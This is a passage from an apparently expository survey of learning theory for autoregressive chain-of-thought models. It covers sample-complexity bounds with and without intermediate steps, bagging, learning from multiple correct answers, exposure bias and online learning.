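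The theory treats a prompt and its whole chain as one example. The prompts must be independent draws from $P$, but the tokens within a chain may depend on one another in any way. In the realizable setting, an unknown $f$ in a base class $F$ generates all the chains.

In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) studied an earlier version with a separate predictor for each step. If each predictor has error at most $\varepsilon/T$ when it receives the correct earlier tokens, then by the union bound all $T$ predictors are right on a new chain with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. In that case the first generated token is correct, so the second predictor receives the correct string, and so on to the end. Learning one predictor to error $\varepsilon$ takes a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so reaching error $\varepsilon/T$ takes a sample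 size that grows at least in proportion to $T$.

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, use the same predictor at every step, as language models do. If $F$ is finite, running its members for $T$ steps produces at most $|F|$ different functions, so the counting bound doesn't depend on $T$. If the 61-weight network with 8-bit weights reads the last ten bits and generates the next one, 6,860 examples are enough at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$ for any $T$, even if the training data contain only prompts and answers.

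When $F$ is infinite with VC dimension $d$, the bound depends on whether the data include the intermediate steps. Without them, a prompt could lead to any of about $2^T$ strings, depending on $f$. The answers for $m$ prompts therefore depend on the values of $f$ on up to $m2^T$ strings. Sauer's lemma gives at most $(em2^T/d)^d$ labellings of these strings, so the end-to-end class has VC dimension at most order $dT$. With the steps, the data contain the $mT$ strings that occurred, and the same calculation gives a bound of order $d\log T$.

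*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) describes a simple class that needs the factor $T$ when the steps are hidden. Each predictor has its own infinite sequence of bits. If the input is the beginning of that sequence, the predictor returns the next bit, and otherwise it returns 0. The class has VC dimension 1. An example with $T = 3$ uses the sequences that start with 000, followed by any three bits $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$.

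| Prompt | Generated tokens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, $b_1$ | $b_1$ |
| 00 | 0, $b_1$, $b_2$ | $b_2$ |
| 000 | $b_1$, $b_2$, $b_3$ | $b_3$ |

The three answers can be any three bits, so the end-to-end class shatters these prompts. In general, its VC dimension is $T$. But a learner that sees the whole chain for the prompt 000 learns all three answers from one example. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran also prove that when the learner sees only final answers, the number of examples needed can grow at practically any rate between constant and linear in $T$, depending on the class.

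When the training examples include the intermediate steps, the factor $\log T$ is avoidable. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proved that order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to reproduce whole chains of binary tokens, the same as for a single token. Li's method is far too slow to use. Li also showed that an algorithm that returns an arbitrary consistent predictor can need the factor $\log T$.

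Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the optimal rate by training several consistent predictors on random resamples of the data and generating each token by majority vote. No single predictor has to be right at every step, because the vote needs only a majority to be right at each one, and different predictors can be wrong at different steps. For $T = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the method uses 18 predictors.

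| Training data | Learner | Growth of the sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Any consistent predictor | $dT$ |
| All steps | Any consistent predictor | $d\log T$ |
| All steps | Vote of consistent predictors | $d$ |

### One call to the base-class finder

The intermediate steps can also make the computation feasible. A prompt $x$ with its chain gives $T$ labelled examples for the base predictor: $x$ with label $y_1$, $x\,y_1$ with label $y_2$, and so on. A predictor that fits all $mT$ examples reproduces every chain in the sample, so one call to a consistent-hypothesis finder for $F$ is enough. If that finder is efficient and the VC dimension of $F$ is polynomial in the size of the problem, the end-to-end function is efficiently learnable.

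If $F$ consists of single threshold units applied to the last $n$ bits, the finder is linear programming. Joshi and colleagues prove that when the examples omit the intermediate steps, no efficient learner, even an improper one, exists for the same class, assuming that threshold circuits of polynomial size and some fixed depth have no efficient learner. This assumption is unproven, but it would follow from the hardness of breaking RSA or from any of several other assumptions in the earlier table on improper learning. The proof shows that one threshold unit, applied repeatedly to a suitably encoded input, can simulate a threshold circuit of this kind.

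RSA decryption is one function that the steps make easy. In the earlier example with $N = 33$, the private exponent is 7, or 0111 in four-digit binary. Suppose the chain records the running product of the selected powers after each digit, read from right to left. For the ciphertext 26, the chain is 26, 20, 5, 5.

Each token reveals one digit of the key. The product changed from 26 to 20, so the second digit from the right is 1. It stayed at 5 in the last step, so the fourth digit is 0. A finder only has to test two possibilities per digit, or about 4,096 tests for a 2,048-digit exponent, compared with $2^{2048}$ candidate keys. An attacker with only the public key can't produce these running products.

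The steps don't help if the base class has no efficient finder. For networks with five hidden threshold units, the case $T = 1$ is the ordinary fitting problem, which is NP-hard.

Someone also has to supply the intermediate steps, and using fewer steps makes each one harder to learn. Malach shows that parity, which gradient descent can't learn efficiently from answers alone, becomes learnable by linear predictors with only $O(\log n)$ intermediate tokens. If each step instead computes the parity of up to $k$ bits, about $n/k$ steps are enough, but the time gradient methods need to learn one step grows exponentially with $k$.

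### Several correct answers

The results above assume that each prompt has only one correct answer, but a theorem can have many valid proofs, and a training set usually contains one of them. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to a finite class $R$. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way. Maximum likelihood, the usual training objective for language models, can fail here because it fits the demonstrator's choices, which may follow no simple pattern. A different learner needs only on the order of $\ln|R|/\varepsilon$ demonstrations for a fixed $\delta$, however many correct answers there are.

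For infinite classes, demonstrations can be much less informative than the full set of correct answers. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the answers 1, 2 and 3. Under most rules in the class, 1 is always correct, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the input. Under one exceptional rule, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. A learner that sees all the correct answers for a single input can tell which kind of rule applies. It can then answer every input correctly by always giving 1 under an ordinary rule, or always giving 2 under the exceptional one.

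But a demonstrator who never gives the answer 1 produces a list of 2s and 3s that fits both kinds of rule. Suppose the learner answers 1 on a new input with probability $p$. Its error is $p$ under the exceptional rule and $(1-p)/2$ under an ordinary rule that chose between 2 and 3 at random for each input. One of these is always at least $1/3$, so no number of demonstrations can guarantee an error below $1/3$.

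Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues show that even for learnable classes, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ when each input has at most $\ell$ correct answers. With $\ell = 3$, dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten can multiply the sample size by 1,000, compared with about ten when each example includes all the correct answers. This is compatible with the $1/\varepsilon$ rate for finite classes, since the classes that need $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ demonstrations are infinite.

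*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) considers a learner that may give several answers and receives credit for its best one. It obtains the $1/\varepsilon$ rate when the learner gives two or more answers, even if the demonstrations are imperfect.

### When outputs change later inputs

A guarantee for single tokens gives only a weak guarantee for a long text. Suppose a network's next token is wrong with probability 0.0001 when the preceding text is correct. Over 1,000 tokens, we would expect 0.1 mistakes if someone corrected each one before the network continued. When the network generates text without correction, its first mistake becomes part of its input, and the training distribution may contain nothing similar. If every later token is then wrong, the expected number of wrong tokens is about 48.

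This mismatch between training on correct text and running on generated text is called exposure bias, and its size varies. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) compares a model's continuations of 4,096 sequences of trading messages with the real continuations. The divergence grew 3.1 times between the first 25 messages and the last 25. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) also finds a considerable loss of quality for audio, but cites experiments in which the effect on text models was small.

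One remedy is DAgger, a training method that *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies to document search. DAgger runs the network by itself, has an expert supply the right next output for each situation the network reaches, and adds these examples to the training data. This requires an expert who can label any situation, including ones that no competent person would get into. The new examples also depend on the network's earlier behaviour, so they are not independent draws from a fixed $P$.

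Online learning theory does not assume that inputs are drawn independently. In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026), an adversary chooses each prompt, and the learner sees the correct chain after answering. The number of mistakes is then at most the Littlestone dimension of $F$, whatever $T$ is. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force when $T = 1$. It can be infinite even when the VC dimension is small. For a single threshold on the real line, the adversary can always pick an input between the largest known 0 and the smallest known 1, and declare the learner's answer wrong.

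These results assume a deterministic predictor, whereas language models usually choose tokens at random. Doron-Arad and colleagues construct a class of only two random predictors that is easy to learn one token at a time, but if the learner sees only the final token, the expected number of extra mistakes can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

An agent that sends messages or edits files also changes what it reads next. Li's theorem allows the predictor to read the results of such actions, but only as part of a context that stays fixed while the chain grows. For an agent, each function $h$ produces its own distribution of inputs, $P_h$, while the training data come from the demonstrator's runs. If $h$ matches the demonstrator throughout a run with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the same actions have the same effects, the agent rarely leaves the situations the data cover. For any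 other $h$, a small error on the demonstrator's inputs does not limit its error under $P_h$. Estimating $D$ for the changed-distribution bound would require inputs from $P_h$, and collecting them means running $h$ first.
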